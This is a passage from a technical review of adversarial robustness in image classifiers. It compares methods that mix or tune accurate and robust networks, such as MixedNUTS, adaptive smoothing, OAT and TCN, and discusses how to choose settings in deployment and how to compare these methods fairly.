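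The condition is a proof only if the developer can prove a lower limit on the margin. Some robust classifiers allow this, because their probabilities provably change by no more than a known amount within the budget. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives a similar guarantee, again with α of at least 0.5, for networks made of several specialized subnetworks. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, attacks can only estimate the margin. Bai and colleagues estimated that a class probability in one TRADES network changes by 0.125 on average within a budget of 8/255. This average probably understates the risk, because it includes all ten classes, most of which have probabilities near zero.

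### A separate weight for each image

No single α is best for every image. The accurate network does better on clean images, and the robust network does better on images altered to fool the accurate one. If an attack targets only the robust network, the accurate network is usually unaffected and does better.

Bai and colleagues prove that choosing α separately for each image can make the mixture correct whenever either classifier is correct. The rule in their proof depends on the correct label, so the proof shows that a good choice of α exists but not how to find it without the label. In practice, they train a third network, the "mixing network", to choose α. It takes intermediate features from both classifiers and trains on clean and attacked images while the classifiers stay fixed. With about 68 million parameters, it is a large network, though small compared with the 500 million in the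 two largest classifiers they mix.

Its design comes from a detector of adversarial examples, and other researchers had already defeated that detector by attacking it together with the classifier. An attacker could likewise try to push α down, so that the vulnerable network gets more weight. Bai and colleagues therefore tested the complete system with four attacks:

- PGD-20 without access to the mixing network's gradient
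- PGD-20 with the gradient of the whole system
- AutoAttack with the gradient of the whole system
- AutoAttack with an added component that tries to lower α

The table shows CIFAR-100 results for mixing networks trained against each of the first three attacks. For AutoAttack, training used only its two versions of PGD.

| Attack in training | Clean | PGD-20, partial gradient | PGD-20, full gradient | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, lowering α |
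|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20, partial gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD-20, full gradient | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

A mixing network trained only against the weakest attack seems to preserve the robust classifier's 40.86% accuracy under PGD-20, but loses over 16 points under AutoAttack. Training against AutoAttack recovers more than half of those points but lowers clean accuracy by 3 points. The component that lowers α causes almost no further drop in accuracy.

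A fixed α provides most of the benefit of mixing without a mixing network. On CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy held at 90%, a fixed α gave 52.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20, and the best mixing network gave 55.7%.

For their strongest models, Bai and colleagues also limit α in use, to between 0.96 and 1 on CIFAR-10. An attacker who fully controlled the mixing network could then lower α only to 0.96, where the robust network needs a margin of 0.042. So the margin condition still protects most of the robustness if the mixing network fails.

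The next table compares the mixtures with their components under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The accurate components have no robust accuracy.

| Image set and robust component | Accurate network: clean | Robust network: clean | Robust network: AutoAttack | Mixture: clean | Mixture: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, older | 95.28% | 84.92% | 53.09% | 91.51% | 42.78% |
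| CIFAR-10, newer | 98.50% | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, older | 91.38% | 69.17% | 36.98% | 80.90% | 32.94% |
| CIFAR-100, newer | 91.38% | 75.22% | 42.67% | 85.21% | 38.72% |

Mixing is most worthwhile on CIFAR-100, where it raises clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points and lowers robust accuracy by about 4. On CIFAR-10, it lowers robust accuracy by more than it raises clean accuracy. The newer robust network used on CIFAR-10 already classifies 93% of clean images correctly, so the accurate network has few mistakes to correct.

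### MixedNUTS: changing the robust network's confidence

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the mixing network and changes the margins directly. It makes the robust network's confident predictions more confident and its uncertain ones less confident, which exaggerates the pattern that makes mixing work. Neither classifier needs further training.

The accurate network gives probability 1 to its preferred class and 0 to every other. Its own confidence is worse than useless here, because an ordinary network is often more certain when an attack has fooled it than when it is right about a clean image. For the robust network, MixedNUTS first rescales the logits of each image to mean 0 and variance 1, then changes each rescaled logit z to

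s · |u|ᵖ · sign(u), with u = GELU(z + c)

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that brings negative values close to zero. The constant c is negative, so only scores well above the average remain clearly above zero after this step. The power p then widens the differences, and s sets the overall scale. On CIFAR-100, p is 3.57, which turns a u of 0.5 into 0.08 and a u of 2 into 11.9. An image for which no class scores clearly highest therefore ends up with nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The weight α is 0.986, so a margin of only 0.014 guarantees that the robust network's prediction prevails, but many of its low-confidence predictions now have even smaller margins.

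Rescaling the robust network's confidence leaves the order of its classes and its own accuracy almost unchanged. This would be of no use with a single classifier, but in a mixture it determines which network's prediction prevails when the two disagree.

To find the four numbers, Bai and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Attack the robust network on about 1,000 images and record the smallest margins found.
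2. Try 512 combinations of s, p and c.
3. For each combination, set α so that a chosen share of the correctly classified attacked images, such as 98.5%, keep the required margin.
4. Pick the combination that leaves the fewest clean mistakes with margins too large for the accurate network to correct.

On one graphics processor, the attack takes about an hour for CIFAR-100 and three hours for ImageNet, but it only has to run once. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop. The user sets the share in step 3, and lowering it increases clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

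That share is only approximate, because the attack in step 1 targets the robust network with its original logits. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the target was 98.5%, and the finished mixtures kept 98.1% and 98.0% of the robust network's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, the target was 99%, and the mixture kept 98.2%.

| Image set | Robust network: clean | Robust network: AutoAttack | MixedNUTS: clean | MixedNUTS: AutoAttack | Extra computation |
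|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 95.19% | 69.71% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 83.08% | 41.80% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% | 101% |

On all three image sets, the mixture gains more clean accuracy than it loses in robust accuracy. RobustBench lists it third for robustness on CIFAR-100, behind its own robust component and a modified version of that component. Its clean accuracy is about 8 points higher than that of either model.

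Most of the benefit of MixedNUTS comes from its change to the logits. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, MixedNUTS had 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, while a plain mixture of the same two networks had 77.6% and 39.9%. Compared with the robust network alone, the plain mixture gained little more than 2 points of clean accuracy and lost about 3 points of robust accuracy.

MixedNUTS's advantage over adaptive smoothing is less clear. On CIFAR-100, both methods mix the same networks. MixedNUTS has 3.1 points more robust accuracy but 2.1 points less clean accuracy, so neither is better on both measures. In a side experiment, MixedNUTS was tuned on only 100 images and reached 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. Adaptive smoothing's 85.21% and 38.72% are within sampling error of those results. However, MixedNUTS doesn't need the third network that adaptive smoothing uses, or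 the adversarial training for it.

A fair test of MixedNUTS requires a special attack, because the accurate network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues let the attacker follow the gradient of a smoother mixture that makes similar predictions. Their attack also partly bypasses the change to the robust network's logits. Without the bypass, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, higher than that of the robust component, and AutoAttack's gradient-free part broke 12 images that the other parts had missed. The gradient-free part broke no additional images once the bypass was included, which is good evidence against gradient masking.

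They also compared trade-off curves on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the TRADES networks trained with β = 0 and β = 6 as components. Both MixedNUTS and plain mixing did much better than TRADES networks trained for the balances in between. Since a mixture is larger than one network, they also trained a TRADES network of matching size, which did no better than the original. They kept the smaller network's training settings, though, so a well-tuned large network might close some of the gap.

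### Whether one set of weights can serve both aims

Mixing would be unnecessary if a single network could match the accurate classifier's accuracy and the robust classifier's robustness. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, argue that this is hard for any network with fixed weights. They averaged the weights within each filter and found, across several architectures, that these averages are much more tightly clustered in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

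Wei and colleagues start from the approximation that, for small budgets, the loss on an attacked image is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the size of the clean loss's gradient with respect to the image. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large gradients and ordinary training does not, so the two move the weights in different directions from the same starting point. They conclude that one fixed network can hardly contain both kinds of weights.

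The argument shows that two training objectives lead to different weights. It does not rule out a third set of weights that does well on both, which the paper calls "difficult" rather than impossible. Networks with separate normalization layers also weaken the claim, because nearly all their weights serve both the accurate and the robust mode.

As a remedy, they propose AW-Net, whose weights depend on the image. A router estimates the probability that the image is clean. Every normalization layer in the main network has one branch for clean images and one for attacked images, and the router's estimate determines how much each contributes. The router also multiplies every filter by a factor between 0 and 8. Split-Mix blends its normalization layers in much the same way, but the user chooses the blend.

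AW-Net cannot remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that comes from the data. The router's weights are fixed, so the whole system is still one fixed function from images to labels. The bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task applies to every such function, including mixtures that set α automatically. Input-dependent weights can help a network use its capacity better, but they give it no information beyond the image. A user who knows that attacks are likely can add that information by changing a setting.

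On CIFAR-10, AW-Net had 93.08% clean accuracy and 44.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A WideResNet with slightly more parameters and the same training method had 90.14% and 46.63%. Wei and colleagues rank networks by the average of the two accuracies, and AW-Net's is 0.4 points higher. On CIFAR-100, AW-Net had 73.98% clean and 17.48% robust accuracy, and its average of 45.73% is also the highest in their comparison. But this average is a poor guide to the trade-off, because the accurate component in adaptive smoothing, with 91.38% clean accuracy and no robustness, would score almost the same, at 45.69%.

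In a more informative experiment, Wei and colleagues compared AW-Net with a combination of an ordinary network, a robust one and a detector that chooses between them. At similar size, the combination had 93.30% clean accuracy and 50.11% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, against 93.08% and 52.37% for AW-Net. Adjusting individual filters therefore seems to improve only slightly on switching between whole networks. Their test of an attack tailored to AW-Net is unconvincing, because robust accuracy rose to 54.07% under it. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as much damage as one who ignores it, so the tailored attack was probably weak.

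### The cost of running two networks

The extra computation depends on how large the accurate network is compared with the robust one. In MixedNUTS, it ranges from 25% on CIFAR-10, where the robust network takes about four times as much computation as the accurate one, to 101% on ImageNet, where the two take about the same amount. Adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-100 uses 51% more computation than its robust component alone, because the mixing network also has to run. Storage roughly doubles in every case. OAT adds under 2% to the computation and about half to the storage, and TCN adds less than 5% to either.

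The models differ far more in scale than in these percentages. The MixedNUTS model for CIFAR-10 needs more than fifty times as much computation per image as the ResNet34 that OAT and FLOAT use, and its robust component was also trained on 50 million artificial images. Its high accuracy is therefore not evidence that mixing outputs works better than conditioning a single network, and none of these papers compares the two methods using equal components.

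Distillation avoids running two classifiers by training one network to imitate both. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi and Takeishi, 2026) transfers features from a clean and a robust teacher to a single student. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding the clean teacher raised clean accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same. However, the student's balance between accuracy and robustness is fixed, so the user can't adjust it after training, as they can with mixing.

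Mixing requires two trained networks, but ordinary training is so much faster than adversarial training that training two networks of similar size takes little longer than training one dedicated robust model. Changing the balance afterwards takes no extra computation, or very little with MixedNUTS, and a developer who downloads both networks need not train anything. Adaptive smoothing with a mixing network saves less training, because the mixing network needs adversarial training of its own. A deployed device can skip the accurate network when α is 1, but it has to run both networks at every setting between the extremes.

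## Choosing the setting in deployment

All of these methods require the user to choose a number. One reviewer of the OAT paper asked for a rule of thumb for choosing λ, but the published paper does not give one.

### The expected-accuracy rule

A natural goal is to classify as many inputs correctly as possible. If attackers have altered a share p of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

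On SVHN, OAT's most accurate setting has 2.64 points more clean accuracy than its most robust setting but 24.84 points less robust accuracy. If attackers alter a fraction p of inputs, the two settings have equal expected accuracy when (1 − p) · 2.64 = p · 24.84, which gives p of about 9.6%. The accurate setting is better below this threshold and the robust setting above it. For example, if attackers alter 2% of inputs, expected accuracy is 95.9% at the accurate setting and 93.8% at the robust one.

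This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on an attacked input costs c times as much as an error on a clean one, the threshold becomes

p = 2.64 / (2.64 + 24.84 · c)

It falls to about 1.1% with c = 10 and about 0.1% with c = 100, and rises to 52% with c = 0.1. A face-recognition lock and a photo-sorting app could therefore need opposite settings even if attackers altered the same share of their images. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) makes a similar point about training. In its tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, putting more weight on robustness lowered the error under attack but raised the ordinary error, so the best weight depends on which measure the developer cares about.

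The λ that gives the highest expected accuracy can differ from p, even though OAT's training loss has the same form as the rule, because the rule uses accuracy rather than loss. On CIFAR-10 with p = 40%, for example, OAT's expected accuracy is 73.7% at λ = 0.4 and 74.0% at λ = 0.1. Among the settings with published CIFAR-10 results, λ = 0 is best up to p = 9.2%, λ = 0.1 from there to about 50%, and λ = 1 above about 52%. Between about 50% and 52%, λ = 0.2 leads by a few hundredths of a point. A user who follows this rule therefore gains almost nothing from fine control of λ.

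### Attackers who choose their moment

The rule needs a value for p, which users rarely know. Past data may not help, because p can depend on the setting itself. Suppose a device runs OAT's robust SVHN setting 90% of the time and the accurate one otherwise. Its robust accuracy would average 59.7% against attacks at random moments. But an attacker who can recognize the accurate setting, perhaps by sending test images that the two settings classify differently, can wait for it, and robust accuracy is then only 37.3%. Against this attacker, running the robust setting 90% of the time lowers clean accuracy without improving robustness.

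Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, combine the expected-accuracy rule with an attacker of this kind. Their system keeps several networks and draws one at random for each image. The defender chooses the probabilities that maximize expected accuracy, assuming that the attacker has learned them by probing the system or watching its traffic and will respond with the most damaging attack. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) makes the same assumption about computer systems that change their configuration as a defense, and warns that attackers can exploit the switching policy.

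The robust accuracies in the rule may also be wrong. On CIFAR-10, TCN's settings of 0 and 8/255 tie at p = 16% if the user measures robust accuracy with PGD-20 at a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the 8/255 setting has a robust accuracy of 25.28% instead of 45.16%. The 0 setting should have no more than its 11.68% under PGD-20, so the tie moves to between 20% and 32%. A user who calibrated with PGD-20 and expected attacks on 18% of inputs would choose 8/255, which is the wrong setting against an attacker as strong as AutoAttack.

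### A fixed requirement

Users can avoid estimating p by setting a minimum for one accuracy and maximizing the other on validation data. For example, if a user needs at least 89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, λ = 0.2 is the most robust OAT setting with published results that meets the requirement. Raising the minimum to 90% leaves only λ = 0, whose robust accuracy is 33 points lower. Users can spot such drops by looking at the whole trade-off curve before setting a minimum.

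The validation set has to be large enough to show differences in accuracy between settings. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about one percentage point, while OAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies by only 1.8 points across its nonzero settings.

If the setting never changes, attackers cannot wait for a moment when the network is less robust. A fixed setting also means the user needs the control only once, so a tunable network is mainly useful during development.

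### A signal about the surroundings

A self-driving car like the one Wang and colleagues had in mind would instead change its setting as it drives. But the signal for switching has to indicate deliberate attacks. Fog is not a suitable signal, because it makes driving harder without making attacks more likely, and accuracy under PGD attacks is no evidence that a network handles fog better.

Even a good signal may improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose attackers alter 1% of inputs, and an alarm goes off for 80% of those and 5% of the rest. When the alarm is on, about 14% of inputs are attacked, so OAT on SVHN should switch to its robust setting. This raises expected accuracy by 0.07 points over never switching, and even a perfect alarm would raise it by only 0.25 points. The alarm becomes useful if errors on attacked inputs are much more harmful than other errors. If they are ten times as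 harmful, switching helps as much as a 1.9-point gain in clean accuracy would, whereas always using the robust setting is slightly worse than never using it. These gains disappear if attackers learn to avoid the alarm.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a device that can trade robustness for lower energy use choose its setting based on how dangerous its surroundings are and how much battery power is left. Relying on the battery level is risky because a low charge reduces protection without reducing the threat, and an attacker may be able to predict when the charge will be low.

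A person can also provide the signal. The reviewer who asked for a rule of thumb thought the control would be most useful where someone decides how aggressively the classifier should behave, and suggested testing it on medical images.

### Automatic selection for each input

Hou and Liu suggest that future work could infer the threat level or use a detector of adversarial examples, so that TCN's user would not have to supply a budget. Other systems already choose between classifiers for every image. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training*, do it with entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities:

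entropy = −Σ qₖ · log qₖ

where qₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero if one class gets 100%, and highest if all classes get the same probability.

Gong and colleagues' system contains three classifiers, trained against ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks. Small hypernetworks generate most of the weights, so the system has 4.9 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for a single ordinary ResNet-50. Every image goes through all three classifiers, and the system returns the output with the lowest entropy. They also tried adding a fourth, trained only on clean images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results.

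| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ₂ attack | ℓ₁ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ∞ | 84.05% | 42.48% | 53.34% | 23.72% |
| Trained against ℓ₂ | 86.85% | 26.71% | 62.70% | 52.11% |
| Trained against ℓ₁ | 89.02% | 0.02% | 0.99% | 77.70% |
| Trained on clean images | 90.24% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| Lowest entropy of the three robust classifiers | 82.28% | 40.33% | 60.28% | 68.13% |
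| Lowest entropy of all four | 90.18% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

Selecting among the three robust classifiers keeps most of each one's strength, but clean accuracy falls below that of any of the three. Adding the clean classifier raises clean accuracy by 8 points but removes all the robustness. Gong and colleagues think this happens because the clean classifier has the lowest entropy when an attack fools it. If so, the attacker doesn't have to target the selection rule, because fooling the clean classifier also makes it the most confident. Running OAT at several values of λ and keeping the most confident output would probably fail in the same way if λ = 0 were included.

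The 40.33% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks may also be too high. The classifier trained against ℓ₁ attacks has almost no resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, so an attacker could target it alone and push it towards a very confident mistake. Gong and colleagues' main results do not include such an attack. Averaging the three outputs would make it harder for one classifier to determine the prediction. In their tests, averaging raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks to 42.63%, but accuracy fell sharply against an attacker who picks the worst of the three attacks for each image.

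Training the selector does not remove the problem. Bai and colleagues' mixing network lost much of its robustness under attacks stronger than those used in its training, which is one reason to limit its range of choices. An OAT user could similarly restrict an automatic selector to nonzero values of λ. On CIFAR-10, this would keep robust accuracy under PGD-7 at about 50% whatever the selector chose, but the selector could then adjust very little.

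### Do attacks transfer between settings?

Keeping the setting secret would be a defence if an attack made at one setting failed at the others. Wang and colleagues attacked OAT at the same λ they were testing, so their results do not show whether attacks carry over between settings. The closest evidence comes from networks that share weights but switch at random between other kinds of settings.

In Fu and colleagues' method, the setting is numerical precision, the number of bits used for each weight and intermediate value. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so lower precision means coarser rounding. Each training step uses a randomly chosen precision, and each precision has its own normalization layers. In deployment, the network runs at a random precision between 4 and 16 bits. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

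| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | Random precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 82.02% | 82.16% |
| PGD-20 at a randomly chosen precision | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| PGD-20 on the average output of all precisions | 51.17% | 60.14% |
| AutoAttack | 47.18% | 54.56% |

Attacks transfer poorly between precisions, but the 14-point gain under PGD-20 shrinks by about a third when the attacker averages over the precisions. The gain under AutoAttack is 7.4 points, and it may be smaller against a version that averages over the precisions, which Fu and colleagues do not report. The gain also depends on the attacker not knowing the precision, since robust accuracy was noticeably lower when the attack and the network used the same low precision.

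*David and Goliath* (2024) studies attacks made on 32-bit networks and then used on 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Their success depended strongly on the combination of attack and model. Rounding can erase or enlarge a small change to an input, so a user cannot count on a change in precision to stop an attack.

In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) switch between types of normalization layer. They first compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that each used a single type. Accuracy was around 50% when the attack targeted the same network and mostly around 70% when it came from a network with another type. They then built one network that chooses at random between two types in each of its 20 normalization layers, which gives about a million possible paths. When the path under attack and the path in use differed in ten layers, accuracy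 under PGD averaged 61.09%, compared with 52.16% for an ordinary network. This is still below the 70% or so seen between separate networks, so attacks seem to transfer better between paths that share filters.

Dong and colleagues' results under stronger attacks are hard to believe. Their network, which draws a path at random, had 60.69% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 65.61% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. One likely cause is that an image that fools one path may not fool the path drawn for the final test. Their results with DeepFool fit this explanation, since DeepFool stops just past the nearest decision boundary and a small shift of the boundary can undo the attack. An ordinary network had 0.35% accuracy under DeepFool, while theirs had 76.73%. An attacker who averages over many paths could make images that still work after the boundary shifts.

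Attacks on OAT probably transfer well between nonzero values of λ, because these settings share every filter and behave almost alike. They may transfer less well between λ = 0 and the nonzero values, because the two use different normalization layers. An attacker who does not know the setting can run PGD on the loss averaged over all settings. With 12 settings, this takes about 12 times as much computation, which is feasible for a single image.

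### Hiding or randomizing the setting

A secret setting therefore gives some protection against an attacker who makes only one attempt, but the setting in use still needs to be robust. Drawing the setting at random can also provide new compromises between clean and robust accuracy. If the attacker must commit to an image before the draw, average robust accuracy is at least the average of the settings' robust accuracies, because knowing the draw in advance could only help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, OAT could use λ = 0 for a random half of images and λ = 0.1 for the rest. It would then have 91.5% clean accuracy and, judging by the published PGD-7 results, at least 33.9% robust accuracy, a compromise that none of its published settings offers.

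Choosing a network at random can lower accuracy under attack if the probabilities are poorly chosen. Sengupta and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST against four attacks. Choosing among the networks with equal probability gives 76.7% accuracy under the most damaging attack, while the best single network has 80%. By the figures in their table, using the best network 60% of the time and one of the others 40% would give about 84%. But they tried the most damaging attack on only 20 images, so these differences are uncertain.

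As with FLOAT's noise, randomizing the setting fails against attackers who can resubmit an image. In the OAT example, they would soon get λ = 0. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because fixed defences are easier to test. For example, according to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, one randomized defence came second in a 2017 competition although its developers had not tested it against attackers who knew its transformations. Users are safer if they choose a setting by its robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the setting.

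### Reported use

None of the papers on OAT, TCN or random precision switching reports a deployed system in which an operator changes such a setting. Wang and colleagues write that the need arose in their self-driving applications, but they tested OAT only on standard image sets. Fu and colleagues designed a chip for their method and used a simulator to estimate the chip's speed and energy use. On a simulated device, limiting a larger network to lower precisions saved energy but reduced robustness, while clean accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 84.7%.

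## How the tunable curves compare with fixed adversarial training

Most papers on tunable methods report that one adjustable network does about as well as several dedicated models. The evidence varies a lot because the papers use different networks, attacks and baselines.

| Method | What the setting changes | Image sets | Largest network | Attacks in tests | Fixed baseline | Result against baseline | Extra cost |
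|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | Loss weight | SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 | ResNet34 | PGD-7; three others on SVHN | Mixed loss at each λ | Close; behind at high clean accuracy | 47% more parameters |
| OATS | Loss weight, width | CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | PGD-7 | Slimmable network at each λ | Very close | As OAT, plus normalization layers |
| SOLAR | Loss weight, width | SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | PGD-7 | None, only OATS | Unknown | Under 0.1% more parameters than OATS |
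| FLOAT | Weight noise, normalization | CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | ResNet34 | PGD-7, PGD-20, FGSM, AutoAttack | Mixed loss at four λ | Similar or better | 21 million additions per image |
| SMART | As FLOAT, plus weight masks | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet34 | PGD-7, FGSM | Mixed loss at four λ | Similar | 11 million additions; less storage |
| TCN | Attack budget | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | FGSM, PGD-20, AutoAttack | One model per budget | Mixed under PGD-20, mostly behind under AutoAttack | 4.6% more parameters |
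| Model soups | Mixture of weights | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Vision transformer | AutoPGD | Joint training on three attacks | 5 points less robust | One stored network per ingredient |
| Adaptive smoothing | Mixture of outputs | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Pair with 500 million parameters | PGD-20, AutoAttack | Its own robust component | CIFAR-100: 10 to 12 points more clean accuracy, 4 less robust | Two further networks |
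| MixedNUTS | Mixture of outputs | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Over 50 times ResNet34's arithmetic | Adapted AutoAttack | TRADES at several β | Ahead between the extremes | Second network, 25% to 101% more arithmetic |

The developers of the first six methods report no results on ImageNet, and their largest network has about 36 million parameters. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal and colleagues trained dedicated models with up to 267 million parameters and found that larger ones were more robust. It is not yet known whether one conditioned network can still replace several dedicated ones at that size.

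### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires measuring standard and robust accuracy on the same network at the same setting. The dedicated models need the same architecture as the tunable network and as much training and tuning. The attacks need to be strong enough to expose gradient masking, and training needs to be repeated to show how much the results vary by chance.

Some of FLOAT's reported pairs of clean and robust accuracy may not describe any single network. Kundu and colleagues trained each model three times and, for every setting, reported the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy, each averaged over the three runs. They do not say whether the two values came from the same checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training). The two accuracies can peak at different times, because robust accuracy often falls late in training while clean accuracy is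 still rising. Suppose a network has 88% clean and 56% robust accuracy halfway through training, and 90% and 51% at the end. Reporting the best of each would give 90% and 56%, although the network never had both at the same time.

Picking the best values separately for each setting could also combine results from several checkpoints in one curve. That is fine for dedicated models, which are separate networks, but a FLOAT user has to choose one checkpoint for all settings. If Kundu and colleagues treated OAT and FLOAT alike, the comparison between the two is more reliable than the individual figures.

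OAT's comparison is better matched because Wang and colleagues used the same networks, weight decay and number of training passes for OAT and the dedicated models. But they tried three learning rates and don't explain how they chose when one gave higher clean accuracy and another higher robust accuracy. They also mention no separate validation set. Gowal and colleagues, by contrast, chose checkpoints by their robust accuracy on images held out from both the training and test sets.

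Clean accuracy varies more between training runs than robust accuracy does. Gowal and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 ten times and got 84.85% ± 1.20 clean accuracy and 50.80% ± 0.23 robust accuracy. If these are standard deviations, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. OAT's 1.5-point lead in clean accuracy at λ = 1 on CIFAR-10 could therefore be luck, but its 1.6-point deficit in robust accuracy probably is not. The variation can be smaller: Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trained a ResNet-18 five times and report 82.46% ± 0.41 clean accuracy and 48.39% ± 0.14 robust accuracy.

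Weak attacks can also reverse a ranking. Gowal and colleagues compared six versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The version trained against an attack on the gap between the correct class and its closest rival had the highest robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, at 54.72%. Under a stronger combination of AutoAttack's two PGD versions and a further attack, it had 48.79%, the second lowest, while the best version had 52.76%. On CIFAR-10, OAT and its dedicated models differ by three points or less at most settings, and Wang and colleagues tested them there with only PGD-7, so a stronger attack could easily change which one is ahead.

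### Robust accuracy in the clean mode

OAT, FLOAT and SMART all have about 20% robust accuracy at a setting of 0, where they should behave like ordinary networks. Kundu and colleagues report 0.84% robust accuracy for an ordinary network under the same attack. The next table compares the three methods at a setting of 0 with other CIFAR-10 networks of similar clean accuracy, at an attack budget of 8/255.

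| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.81% | 0.84% (PGD-7) | not reported |
| OAT, clean mode | 92.82% | 21.72% (PGD-7) | not reported |
| FLOAT, clean mode | 95.22% | 21.97% (PGD-7) | no figure given |
| SMART, clean mode | 95.26% | 19.36% (PGD-7) | not reported |
| OATS at full width, λ = 0 | 90.24% | 0.87% (PGD-7) | not reported |
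| Dual batch normalization, clean layers | 94.91% | 0.32% (PGD-10) | 0.10% |
| Dedicated model trained at 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% (PGD-20) | 7.12% |

One explanation is that the clean mode inherits robust features from the filters it shares with the robust mode. SMART offers some support for this. When Kundu and colleagues shared no filter weights between the two modes, the clean mode had 1.18% robust accuracy. This rose to 16.18% when the modes shared the early layers, and to 19.26% with some sharing in the later layers too. But without sharing, even the robust mode had little robustness, so it had few robust features to pass on.

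Shared filters can't fully explain the residual robustness. The network with dual batch normalization in the table also shares all its filters between a clean and a robust mode, yet its clean mode has almost no robustness. FLOAT's clean mode has the same structure because it adds no noise there. OATS, which extends OAT, had 0.87% robust accuracy in experiments by SOLAR's developers. The residual robustness therefore depends on details of training or testing that none of these papers isolates.

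The alternative is gradient masking. A network trained for clean accuracy is often extremely confident, so its loss and gradient on a correctly classified image are close to zero. Rounding can then turn parts of the gradient into exact zeros, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow and little chance to recover in only seven steps.

Several attacks on the clean mode would help decide between the two explanations:

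- AutoAttack's second version of PGD, which follows ratios of differences between logits. These do not shrink just because the network is confident.
- AutoAttack's random search.
- Adversarial images made on the network's robust mode or on a separately trained ordinary network. If these fool the clean mode more often than direct attacks do, the direct attacks are failing.
- PGD with many more steps and random restarts.

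Kundu and colleagues tested FLOAT with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, which leaves out the random search. FLOAT's clean mode is not random, so the standard version would be the better test. If the clean mode's 20% robust accuracy falls by only a few points under the standard version, the mode has real robust features, but a fall almost to zero would mean the 20% came from gradient masking.

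The result may well lie in between. Hou and Liu adversarially trained an ordinary ResNet-18 at a fixed budget of 1/255, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 20.50% under PGD-20 but 7.12% under AutoAttack. This model is also a better comparison for OAT's clean mode than a normally trained network, because its clean accuracy is about the same as OAT's. Fixed training at a very small budget can therefore produce a similar balance of clean and robust accuracy.

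Few users would rely on 20% robust accuracy, but it affects the choice of setting. Under the expected-accuracy rule, OAT's λ = 0 is the best setting on CIFAR-10 until attackers alter 9.2% of inputs. This threshold would fall to 6.2% if λ = 0 had no real robustness and λ = 0.1 kept all of its robustness.

### Which dedicated models to compare with

OAT, FLOAT and SMART are compared mainly with models trained on a mixed loss at values of λ such as 0.1 or 0.2. These models are unusual. Wang and colleagues themselves describe λ = 1 as the default for adversarial training, and researchers who want a different balance normally change the TRADES coefficient β or the attack budget.

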